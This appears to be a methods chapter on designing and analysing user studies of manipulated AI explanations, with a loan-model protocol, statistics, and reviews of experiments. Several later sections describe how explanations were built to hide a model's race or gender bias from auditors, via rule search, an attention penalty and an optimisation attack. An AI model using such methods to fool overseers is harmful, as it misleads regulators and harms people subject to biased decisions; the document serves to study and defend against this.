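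It is safest to screen people before assigning them to an arm. Baer and colleagues did this with a comprehension check and publicly registered their exclusion rules before collecting data. Researchers should report dropouts after assignment separately for each arm. Questions about the explanation, such as which weight was largest, should come after the main decision, because asking them earlier would show people where to look.

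### Whom to recruit and how to pay them

Lay people are cheap and easy to recruit, but different things may mislead them than mislead experts. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Text was the most misleading format for people without AI experience, who switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when shown it. For people with AI experience, the most misleading format was bar charts, at 59.0%. A study that tested only text explanations on beginners would not show which format most misleads experienced users.

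Expertise in AI is also different from expertise in the subject. A lending official may never have heard of SHAP but know that length of employment rarely decides a loan. Adebayo and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of machine learning and checked the ratings with three questions. The loan study would need similar questions about lending.

Time pressure changes what people can check. In *Show me the evidence*, the evidence and explanations disappeared when the time ran out, and participants had to decide without them. This setup is realistic for someone who handles a queue of online claims, but not for a regulator with a month to approve a model.

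Payment should reward correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues paid a bonus of £0.50 only to people who judged all eight answers correctly. Someone with a 70% chance of judging each answer correctly would earn it about 6% of the time, so the bonus would be worth about 3 pence on average. Alqaraawi and colleagues paid £0.50 for each correct prediction on top of £8, which rewards effort on every question. When participants judge a whole model, the bonus should be the same for correctly rejecting a bad model as for correctly approving a good one, or they will lean towards the better-paid verdict.

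### Warnings and base rates

People who expect an attack read explanations differently from ordinary users. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) told participants at the start of its navigation task that wrong suggestions would point in exactly the opposite direction. Many used this rule and had little trouble with suggestions they recognised as wrong. A manipulation study that gave a similar hint would underestimate the danger to people who receive no hint.

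A warning can also increase trust. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Most consistently, people then relied on the AI more in the other cases. If a regulator hears that explanations of young applicants are unreliable, she may become less careful with explanations of other applicants.

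How much to warn participants about manipulation depends on whom they are meant to represent. A patient using a symptom checker probably expects no manipulation, whereas a bank regulator knows that the bank wants approval. To test whether warnings protect people, the researcher can also randomize who receives one.

A high base rate, meaning the share of wrong or manipulated cases, can make participants suspicious even if nobody warns them. Someone who rejected every answer would have been right 75% of the time in the study by Fan and colleagues and 50% of the time in the one by Pafla and colleagues, but only 5% of the time with a tool that errs in 5% of cases. Pafla and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI less performed better, and suggest that its high error rate may be why. Participants can also adapt during a study. In the study by Fan and colleagues, average trust drifted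 down over the 40 questions.

A low base rate is more realistic but gives each person few wrong cases, so the study needs more people. If each regulator judges only one model, she can't learn from a series of attacks, and the problem largely goes away.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

A study of manipulated explanations usually has to hide something from its participants. Sadeghi and colleagues told participants that they were helping to label a large dataset. Pafla and colleagues told participants that an AI had produced all the answers and explanations, although humans had written some of them. They did this because people tend to judge the same material differently when they think a human made it.

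Participants can't fully consent to a deception they don't know about. Usually, an ethics board reviews the deception beforehand, the consent form says that researchers will explain the full purpose at the end, and participants can withdraw their answers once they know it. Pafla and colleagues debriefed their participants and asked them to confirm their consent. A consent form that mentions "inaccurate information" mildly warns participants, so every arm should get the same wording.

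Asking participants what they think the study was about, before the debriefing, shows how many guessed its purpose. The debriefing should correct each specific falsehood, because someone who read a false medical claim may not be able to identify it if told only that some explanations were wrong. Regulators in the same office may talk to each other, which is a reason to delay the debriefing until everyone has taken part. A delay does little harm when the loan model is fictitious, but it is hard to defend when people might act on false medical advice.

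### A protocol for the loan example

The plan below extends the earlier specification. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the bank's retraining make staff more likely to approve a loan model that illegally uses sex? |
| Models | One model marks women down and the other ignores sex. The researchers retrain both with the bank's method. |
| Cases | Every arm sees the same 20 applicants, ten women and ten men, with equal numbers refused. Both models make the same decisions on them before and after retraining. |
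| Four main arms | Staff see the weights from before or after retraining, for one of the two models. |
| Three further arms | For the discriminatory model only, staff see the decisions alone, the chart comparing applicants with the average, or how often changing sex reverses a decision. |
| Participants | Staff who approve lending models take part, each in one arm. If lay people take part, the researchers analyse them separately. |
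| Before assignment | Participants give consent, pass a comprehension check and practise on a car-insurance model without feedback. |
| Instructions | The bank supplied the material. The law forbids lenders to use sex, race, religion or marital status. There is no warning about manipulation. |
| Tasks, in this order | Approve or reject the model and give reasons. Say which entries affect its decisions. With the explanation hidden, predict its decisions on eight new applicants, including part-time men and full-time women. |
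| Time and pay | The session lasts about 45 minutes, with no limit per applicant. Staff get a fixed fee and the same bonus for a correct approval or a correct rejection, if their employer allows it. |
| Exclusions | The researchers exclude people only before assignment and report dropouts for each arm. |
| Debriefing | Staff say what they think the study tested. The researchers then explain the manipulation, show the reversal rate and ask again for permission to use the answers. |
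| Before launch | An ethics board reviews the plan, a few staff try it out, and the researchers register the final version publicly. |

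## Choosing what to record and analysing the answers

The loan study already has three tasks, and researchers could also ask staff how much they trust the model or how clear they found the weights. The answers may conflict, so researchers have to choose the main outcome before they see any results.

### What people say and what they do

User studies can record what people say about a system, through ratings of trust, satisfaction and perceived transparency, and what they do, such as whether they accept an output, detect a false explanation, predict a model's behaviour or make a good decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 collected ratings as well as behaviour. They conclude that ratings don't necessarily show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

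The clearest demonstration comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which used a simulated AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals it justified its answer with four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half with a list of the main ingredients.

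In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to help with. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
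|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The results of the prediction task did not show that one type of explanation would help people catch more errors. The trust ratings from the real task were misleading, because people gave higher ratings to the explanations with which they caught fewer errors.

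Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks gave different results because people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it and simply agree with the AI when judging a meal. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder. The sample is small, but this result is another reason for the loan study to ask for the verdict first.

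The differences in trust were at most a quarter of a point, although the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Neither experiment used manipulated explanations. The researchers also compared averages for two types of explanation, which can't rule out that a person who trusts an AI more is more likely to follow it.

Other studies have found a similar split. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave each of 166 graduates one of three kinds of heatmap and asked them to estimate how often a network classified various kinds of image correctly. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but the estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed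 serious doubts about AI systems but still relied on them heavily.

But ratings and behaviour sometimes move together. The misleading explanations that Sadeghi and colleagues tested raised both people's stated trust and the number of switches. The odds of a higher rating were 2.7 times as great on one question and twice as great on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated willingness to rely on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which would account for 18% of the variation. The paper also reports negative correlations within the study's separate arms, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

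I would therefore collect ratings but treat them as weak evidence about behaviour, and make them the main outcome only if the claim is about trust itself.

### Scores for reliance, trust and detection

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | Wrong outputs that people accept, divided by all wrong outputs they see |
| Underreliance | Right outputs that people reject, divided by all right outputs they see |
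| Trust gap | Mean trust under manipulated explanations minus mean trust under unmanipulated ones |
| Detection rate | Manipulated explanations that people flag, divided by all manipulated explanations they see |

The questions about meals had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Counting these answers as overreliance gives a rate of 37% with similar meals and 52% with ingredients. Underreliance was 22% and 19%, respectively.

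A positive trust gap means that people trusted the manipulated explanations more. The gap measures the effect of manipulation only if both kinds of explanation accompany the same outputs. Even when the gap is zero, people can be at risk of relying on wrong outputs, for example if they rate their trust in those outputs at 6 out of 7 whichever explanation they see.

Overreliance doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Suppose people see 100 wrong AI outputs. In 60 cases, they had already given the same wrong answer and keep it. In the other 40, they had answered correctly but switch to the AI's answer 10 times. Overreliance is 70%, but the AI misled people in only 10 cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance from cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's.

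If participants answer once before they see the AI's advice, researchers can calculate two more precise scores. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong, here 30 times out of 40, or 75%. Relative AI reliance is how often they replace a wrong first answer with the AI's when the advice is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance compared with explanations that listed features, so examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. The photographs of similar meals had the opposite effect on errors, so the type of explanation alone doesn't determine whether people will follow the AI more or less.

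### Separating detection from general distrust

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unmanipulated explanations that people flag, because someone who flags every explanation detects every manipulation.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that every explanation strikes a person as more or less suspicious, and that the person flags those above some threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for honest explanations and another for manipulated ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero, the person can't tell them apart. With H as the detection rate and F as the false-alarm rate,

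d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as in the certified bounds for heatmaps. The criterion c describes the threshold, and a lower value means that people flag more readily.

In a hypothetical experiment, each group of participants judges 100 manipulated and 100 honest explanations. One group first reads a warning that some explanations are dishonest.

| | Manipulated explanations flagged | Honest explanations flagged | d′ | c |
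|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 | 16 | 0.00 − (−0.99) = 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Warning | 69 | 31 | 0.50 − (−0.50) = 0.99 | 0.00 |

Detections rise by 19 and false alarms by 15, but d′ does not change. The warning has made people more suspicious of all explanations without making them any better at telling honest ones from manipulated ones.

More suspicion can still be worth having. If 5% of 1,000 explanations are manipulated, the warning catches about 10 more of the 50 bad ones and adds about 143 false alarms, or 15 for each extra detection. That is a good trade if a missed manipulation costs more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for the best threshold, which in this setting is

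β* = (share honest / share manipulated) × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M).

V_CR and V_H are the values of correctly passing an honest explanation and catching a manipulated one, and C_FA and C_M are the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. People should flag an explanation when a manipulated explanation is at least β* times as likely as an honest one to give the impression they got. The threshold β* is higher when manipulation is rarer or the penalty for a false alarm is larger.

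Research on misinformation shows that general distrust is often mistaken for skill at telling true from false. In the online game Bad News, players learn the tricks of disinformation by spreading it themselves. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that such ratings don't separate distrust from skill, and list re-analyses that do. In one experiment with 1,216 people, general distrust rose by 0.37 standard deviations and the ability to tell true from false by only 0.02.

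An Indian study of 1,002 people was an exception, in which ability improved by 0.45. But everyone in it rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in ability or distrust. The loan study needs the same precaution if it compares answers before and after a warning.

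The choice of items can also create a false improvement. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a set in which people initially believe the false posts and doubt the true ones. If people then become more distrustful of all posts, their ratings of the false ones can fall further than their ratings of the true ones, which looks like better judgement.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning lowered the perceived accuracy of text that a language model had partly invented, without lowering that of genuine text. However, it had no significant effect on whether people liked or shared the material.

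The same method applies when people judge outputs or whole models. For the meals, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a detection and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. The averages give a d′ of 1.10 with photographs of similar meals and 0.83 with ingredients, so the photographs seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also made people readier to reject answers in general (c was 0.22 with photographs and 0.46 with ingredients).

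In the loan study, rejecting the discriminatory model is a detection and rejecting the fair one is a false alarm. Each person judges only one model, so researchers calculate d′ from each arm's rejection rate. The invented figures below show two ways retraining could make staff reject the discriminatory model less often.

| | Reject the discriminatory model | Reject the fair model | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
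| Weights from before retraining | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| Weights from after, if they hide the discrimination | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |
| Weights from after, if they only look more reassuring | 63% | 15% | 1.37 |

If each person judges several explanations, individual hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1 will be common, and they make d′ infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each person's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. For someone who flags all four manipulated explanations, the hit rate H becomes (4 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.90.

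### How many people the study needs

To compare approval rates of p₁ and p₂ in two arms, the number of people needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Suppose 20% of staff would approve the discriminatory model after seeing the honest weights, and the smallest increase that matters is 15 points. Then

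n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 136 per arm.

For an increase of 10 points it would be 291.

That calculation covers only the discriminatory model. To show that retraining raises approval of that model by 15 points more than it raises approval of the fair one, researchers have to compare two differences, and the uncertainty in all four arms adds up. If staff approve the fair model 70% of the time in both of its arms, the study needs 282 people per arm, or 1,128 in total. Few countries have that many officials who approve lending models, so researchers can either settle for detecting only a very large effect or run the full design with lay people and a smaller one with staff.

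Planned sample sizes are worth checking. Kares and colleagues calculated that 174 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size f = 0.175 between three groups, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread within groups. The standard calculation gives about 318 people, so their null results for trust are weaker evidence of no difference than the plan suggests.

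**Several answers from each person.** It is tempting to save on recruitment by asking each person more questions, but answers from one person resemble each other. If r is the correlation between two answers from the same person and m is the number of answers, the variance of an average grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose 200 people each answer 40 items, roughly as in the study by Fan and colleagues, giving 8,000 answers. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the answers carry as much information as 8,000/4.9 ≈ 1,633 independent ones. If r is 0.3, they carry as much as about 630. An analysis that treats all 8,000 as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of 2.2 when r is 0.1 and 3.6 when r is 0.3.

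The formula applies when each participant sees only one type of explanation. If everyone sees both honest and manipulated explanations, a person who trusts everything raises both averages equally, so the comparison can be more precise than the design effect implies.

A mixed model handles both designs. For accepting or rejecting an output, it can take the form

log-odds of acceptance = a + b × M + u + w,

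where M is 1 for a manipulated explanation and 0 for an honest one, u is the person's general tendency to accept, and w is the item's general tendency to win acceptance. The effect of manipulation is b. It may also differ between people and between items, and the model should allow for that where the design makes it possible to estimate. Sadeghi and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to people's switches, with separate terms for each person and each dataset.

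Leaving out the item term is a more common mistake than leaving out the person term. If a study uses ten manipulated texts and one of them is unusually persuasive, recruiting another thousand people will only make the estimated effect of those ten texts more precise. The loan study has an extreme version of this problem because it uses only one discriminatory model. However many staff take part, it can't show how well the bank's method would hide discrimination in other models.

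### Testing many framings

An attacker who can phrase an explanation in many ways needs only one that works, so researchers often test many phrasings. Fan and colleagues combined seven forms of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two layouts into 126 possible framings. Even if none of them had any effect, testing each one separately at the 5% level would produce about six false discoveries.

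The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each framing would need a p-value below 0.0004. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict after the first discovery. When researchers only want a shortlist for further study, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is usually better, because it limits the expected share of false discoveries on the list instead of the chance of even one.

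None of these methods corrects the size of the winning framing's effect. If each framing's trust gap has a standard error of 0.3 points, the best of 126 framings with no real effect will on average appear to raise trust by almost 0.8 points. Researchers should test the winning framing again on new people and report the second result.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing among outcomes, exclusions and subgroups after seeing the data. Preregistration, a dated public plan, makes such choices visible. It should name the main outcome, the statistical model, the sample size, the exclusions and the correction for multiple tests. Researchers may still depart from the plan. Kares and colleagues registered a prediction that Guided Backpropagation would do best, then decided that earlier research didn't support the prediction and treated the question as open. They disclosed the change,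 so readers can take it into account.

### Showing that trust is equal

Suppose 60 people rate their trust under honest explanations and 60 under manipulated ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. The means are 4.6 and 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5 in both groups. The trust gap is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.27, and the p-value is 0.72.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.44, so manipulation may have lowered trust by more than half a point or raised it by almost as much. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that people trust the two kinds of explanation equally, since a smaller study would have been even less likely to find one.

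An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then try to reject two claims: that the true gap is at or below the negative margin, and that it is at or above the positive one. With a margin of 0.5,

(−0.10 + 0.5)/0.274 = 1.46, p = 0.07

(0.5 + 0.10)/0.274 = 2.19, p = 0.02.

Equivalence requires both p-values to be below 0.05, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 200 people per arm and the same means, the standard error would be 0.15, the test statistics would be 2.67 and 4.00, and both p-values would be below 0.01. The researchers could then conclude that any difference in trust is smaller than half a point. They could reach the same result by checking whether the 90% confidence interval, here −0.35 to 0.15, lies entirely within the margin.

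Published studies often skip equivalence tests. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found no significant difference in response bias between two groups and concluded that bias could not explain its results. That conclusion may be true, but it needed an equivalence test to support it. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used equivalence tests to check whether its training had left judgements of certain kinds of statement practically unchanged.

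Setting a margin also lets readers judge a study's results against the study's own standard. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Two of the labels shown above the chat warned about this flattery. Both lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or significantly increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

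The researchers had registered a rule to accept a null result only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Only one of the four comparisons (two labels by two outcomes) meets the rule. In the other three, the interval extends to an improvement of between 0.17 and 0.20. The labels also changed belief in being right by almost as much (0.08 and 0.09) as they changed trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11 for both). The evidence that warnings alter ratings without altering influence is therefore weaker than the title suggests, and both measures of influence were also questionnaire answers.

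### Choosing cases by something the manipulation may have changed

Discarding answers during the analysis can bias a comparison just as dropout can. For example, researchers studying how explanations affect trust might ask people why they trusted or distrusted each output, then analyse only the answers of those who say they went by the explanation, but the manipulation may have changed who gives that reason.

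In the invented example below, each arm has 100 people. With honest explanations, 60 say they relied on the explanation and 40 on their own knowledge, and the average trust rating across all 100 is 5 out of 7. With manipulated explanations, 30 of the 60 who would have relied on the explanation notice something odd, rely on their own knowledge instead, and rate their trust at 2.

| | Honest | Manipulated | Trust gap |
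|---|---|---|---|
| People who went by the explanation | 5.0 (60 people) | 5.0 (30 people) | 0 |
| People who went by their own knowledge | 5.0 (40 people) | 3.7 (70 people) | −1.3 |
| Everyone | 5.0 | 4.1 | −0.9 |

Analysing only the selected answers excludes exactly the participants who noticed the difference, so the result suggests that nobody can tell, although almost a third of the arm could. An equivalence test on those answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more rigorous.

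The choice of which answers to analyse can change the result. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the trust gap was −0.06 among answers that people attributed to the explanation, but about −0.37 among all answers. People attributed about 65% of answers to the explanation whether the output was right or wrong, but these equal shares don't prove that the two groups of answers are comparable, because different people may have done so in each case.

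Researchers can safely filter their data by anything recorded before the explanation appears, such as age, expertise or a first answer. Sadeghi and colleagues did this when they analysed only the cases in which people's first answers differed from the system's. But for their trust ratings they dropped everyone who answered "don't know", which left 140 of 162 people for one question and 148 for the other. Explanations may have changed who felt able to answer, so the comparison of ratings is less secure than the comparison of switches.

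After the first item, earlier explanations can influence even a participant's first answer. By the tenth item, someone may have picked up a false rule from nine manipulated explanations, and their first answer will reflect it. Researchers can collect all the first answers before showing any explanations, or check whether the result also holds for the first item alone. A stated reason for trust is still worth recording, but researchers should analyse it as an outcome, by comparing how many people in each arm give it.

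## When automatic scores look good and people are misled

An explanation can pass an automatic check and still lead a regulator to approve a discriminatory model. Four studies have tested people on deceptive displays for which some automatic score looked good. The scores range from a demanding test of agreement with the model to a check that half of all random explanations would pass. The smallest study had three participants and the largest had more than 900.

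### Bail rules without race

Lakkaraju and Bastani provide the clearest case, because they knew every rule in the model and measured fidelity before asking anyone for a judgment. Their bail model first splits defendants by race and then applies different rules to each group. For example, if a 30-year-old man has a clean record, lives with a partner, earns less than $70,000 and does not pay rent, the model classifies him as risky if he is African American and not risky if he isn't.

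To build the misleading explanation, the researchers had a program search for short, readable rules that agreed with the model as often as possible. They barred race and gender from the rules and rewarded the program for including two features the law students wanted to see, previous jail terms and missed court dates. For comparison, they made two more explanations, one with neither pair of features and one with both. They measured fidelity on defendants held out for testing.

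| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model enough to deploy it | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 0.2% to 41% |
| Race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% (1 of 10) | 0.3% to 45% |
| Neither pair | 97.3% | 70% (7 of 10) | 35% to 93% |
| The two wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% (8 of 9) | 52% to 99.7% |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts are inferred. They add up to 40 instead of the stated 41, and no set of whole numbers matches all four percentages and adds up to 41. The last count could also be 7 of 8, but 8 of 9 fits the paper's claim that the misleading explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model.

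The main result holds despite the small sample. The intervals for the real rules and for the most trusted explanation don't overlap, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.001 with either count. Leaving out race and gender also increased trust when the wanted features were absent (70% against 9.1%, p = 0.008). The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance (p = 0.6), so the study doesn't show that adding the wanted features increased trust. The factor of 9.8 is also very uncertain, because it would have been 4.9 if one more student had trusted the real rules.

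The fidelity scores did not indicate that people would be misled. Of the three explanations, people least trusted the one with the highest fidelity, which was the one that revealed race and gender. A fidelity of 98% is less impressive if the model classifies most defendants as safe, because a rule that classified everyone as safe would also score well.

The earlier survey about forbidden features may have made the students look for race and gender when they saw the rules. Their written reasons suggest that they mostly judged by whether those two features appeared, even though the instructions said the explanations described correlations, not causes. The study also used only one model and one explanation of each kind, so it can't show how often such explanations would work elsewhere.

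In a follow-up, six other students could explore the model by asking for explanations organised around features of their choice, such as race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the exact confidence interval for the proportion who would trust it runs from 0.4% to 64%. The students also had a tool that gave accurate explanations, which a bank that wanted to hide discrimination would not have to provide.

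Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a similar mechanism on 350 people. Their models predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time and favoured men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Unmanipulated feature weights helped people recognise the unfairness when gender was one of the features, but had no significant effect when university was a proxy for gender. This fits how the law students judged the bail rules.

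However, recognising the unfairness did not lead people to correct it. With both kinds of model, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. So someone who would refuse to deploy the bail model might still follow its advice if someone else deployed it. Results improved when the researchers told participants about both the model's bias and the link between university and gender. Participants who were also shown explanations then recognised the unfairness and made fairer decisions.

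### Attention moved away from gender words

Pruthi and colleagues attacked a different score, the share of a network's attention that falls on words an auditor is worried about. Other researchers had already used attention on words like "she" and "he" as evidence of gender bias in models that guess people's occupations. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to keep this share tiny while still telling surgeons from other physicians. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

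R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

Here α is the list of attention weights, which add up to 1, and m has a 1 for each gender word and a 0 for every other word. Multiplying them gives the share of attention on gender words. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is 0.69λ if half the attention falls on gender words and 0.001λ if 0.1% does.

The table shows the results for the type of network that they later used with people.

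| Training | Accuracy | Attention on gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender words removed from the biographies | 93.3% | – |
| No penalty | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| λ = 0.1 | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| λ = 1 | 96.7% | under 0.01% |

The penalty almost eliminated attention on gender words without reducing accuracy. This type of network reads a text in both directions and passes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention, so the words around "she" can carry the gender. On the simpler task of identifying gender from pronouns, the network still got more than 99% of cases right when the researchers set its attention on pronouns to zero after training. The accuracy of a simpler network that can't pass information between words fell to about 50%. That network had compensated for the low attention by enlarging the numbers that represent the gender words.

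Three graduate students who knew nothing about the project then each saw 50 biographies highlighted using ordinary attention, 50 using the new manipulation and 50 using a rival one by Wiegreffe and Pinter. The rival manipulation pushes attention as far as possible from its original pattern. After each biography, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions.

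| Highlights | Predictions that students attributed to gender | Credibility (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' manipulation | 0% | 2.67 |
| Rival manipulation | 0% | 1.00 |

The two manipulations were equally good at removing suspicion that gender influenced the predictions, but the rival one usually put all the attention on a single uninformative word, and all three students gave it the lowest possible rating. A regulator who saw such highlights would probably ask for a better explanation. The share of attention on gender words doesn't measure whether a manipulation is believable.

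The credibility ratings also change what the 0% means. The "no" option read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction". With the rival highlights, the students chose "no" for all 50 biographies but said the highlights did not show what drove the predictions. Since they didn't believe the highlights, they are unlikely to have concluded from them that the network ignored gender. A "no" therefore shows a lack of suspicion, which is weaker than a false belief. The students also answered "no" every time with the new manipulation, but they found it fairly credible, which is better evidence that they were deceived.

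Even that evidence is weak, because there were only three participants. The difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. If we count people instead of answers, three out of three is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. The students agreed with each other almost perfectly, perhaps because they were only checking whether a gender word was highlighted. The 66% is also not a detection rate, because nobody established which individual predictions gender had influenced.

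Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also used biographies and occupations, but recorded whether people overrode the AI. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlights emphasised gender than when they emphasised job-relevant words. Those extra overrides were no more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues found that when the highlights looked relevant, people relied on the AI in ways that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes. Moving highlights away from gender words can therefore change decisions, but probably by much less than one might expect from the drop from 66% to 0%.

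### Explanations steered by a model of human behaviour

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studies a three-step attack by someone who can't see inside the AI or change its recommendations, but controls the feature weights shown on the screen.

1. The attacker collects decisions from people who see an AI's recommendations with various explanations. Li and Yin used 272 people across four tasks.
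2. A small neural network learns to predict each decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right for 65% to 79% of decisions, depending on the task.
3. For each new case, a program adjusts the weights until the network predicts the decision that the attacker wants. In the income task, the attacker wanted people to say that every man earned more than $50,000 and every woman less.

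The third step starts from random numbers rather than a real explanation, so the final weights may contain no information about why the AI made its recommendation. Li and Yin repeated this step five times for each case and averaged the results.

The attack includes one automatic check, that the weights should add up to a number with the same sign as the recommendation:

sign(e₁ + … + eₙ) = sign(y)

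where the e terms are the weights and y is the recommendation, either 1 or −1. If the loan model refuses someone mainly because she is a woman, the true weights might be −6 for sex and −2 for a short work history. Weights of 0 and −8 would pass the check, and so would +50 and −51. For any list of weights with a nonzero sum, either the list or the same list with all its signs reversed will pass, so random lists pass half the time.

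The attack may not enforce this rule. Breaking it adds a fixed penalty of 1, however badly the weights break it, so the penalty gives a gradient-based optimizer no information about how to fix them. Li and Yin also measured the correlation between the sum of the weights and the AI's prediction. Depending on the task, it was between 0.38 and 0.73 for the manipulated explanations, compared with 0.40 to 0.78 for LIME and 0.88 to 0.97 for SHAP. The manipulated explanations were about as consistent as LIME's on this measure, but it is a very weak test of fidelity. The study shows that explanations that pass a weak check can mislead people, but it is not evidence that high-fidelity explanations do.

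In the main experiment, 913 people each judged 15 cases with explanations from SHAP, LIME or the attack. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing error rates between two groups. In the income task, a false positive means saying that someone earns more than $50,000 when they don't.

| Task | Groups compared | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Women and men | Wider (p < 0.05) | No significant change reported |
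| Will this defendant reoffend? | White and Black defendants | Wider (p < 0.05) | No significant change reported |
| Is this text biased? | Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning texts | No significant change reported | Wider (p < 0.01) |
| Is this text toxic? | Texts targeting Black and white people | Borderline (p < 0.1) | No significant change reported |

Manipulation significantly widened one of the two gaps in three of the four tasks. If the attack had no effect and the eight tests were independent, three or more significant results would occur only about 0.6% of the time. The tests aren't independent, because both gaps in each task come from the same people, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. The individual results are less certain, because a Bonferroni correction for eight tests would require p-values below 0.006, and the paper reports only that they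 are below 0.05 or 0.01.

The analysis also adjusted for people's trust in AI models. If this is the trust rating from the survey at the end, the manipulation may have changed it, and adjusting for it could distort the estimated effect. An unadjusted comparison of average gaps would be easier to interpret.

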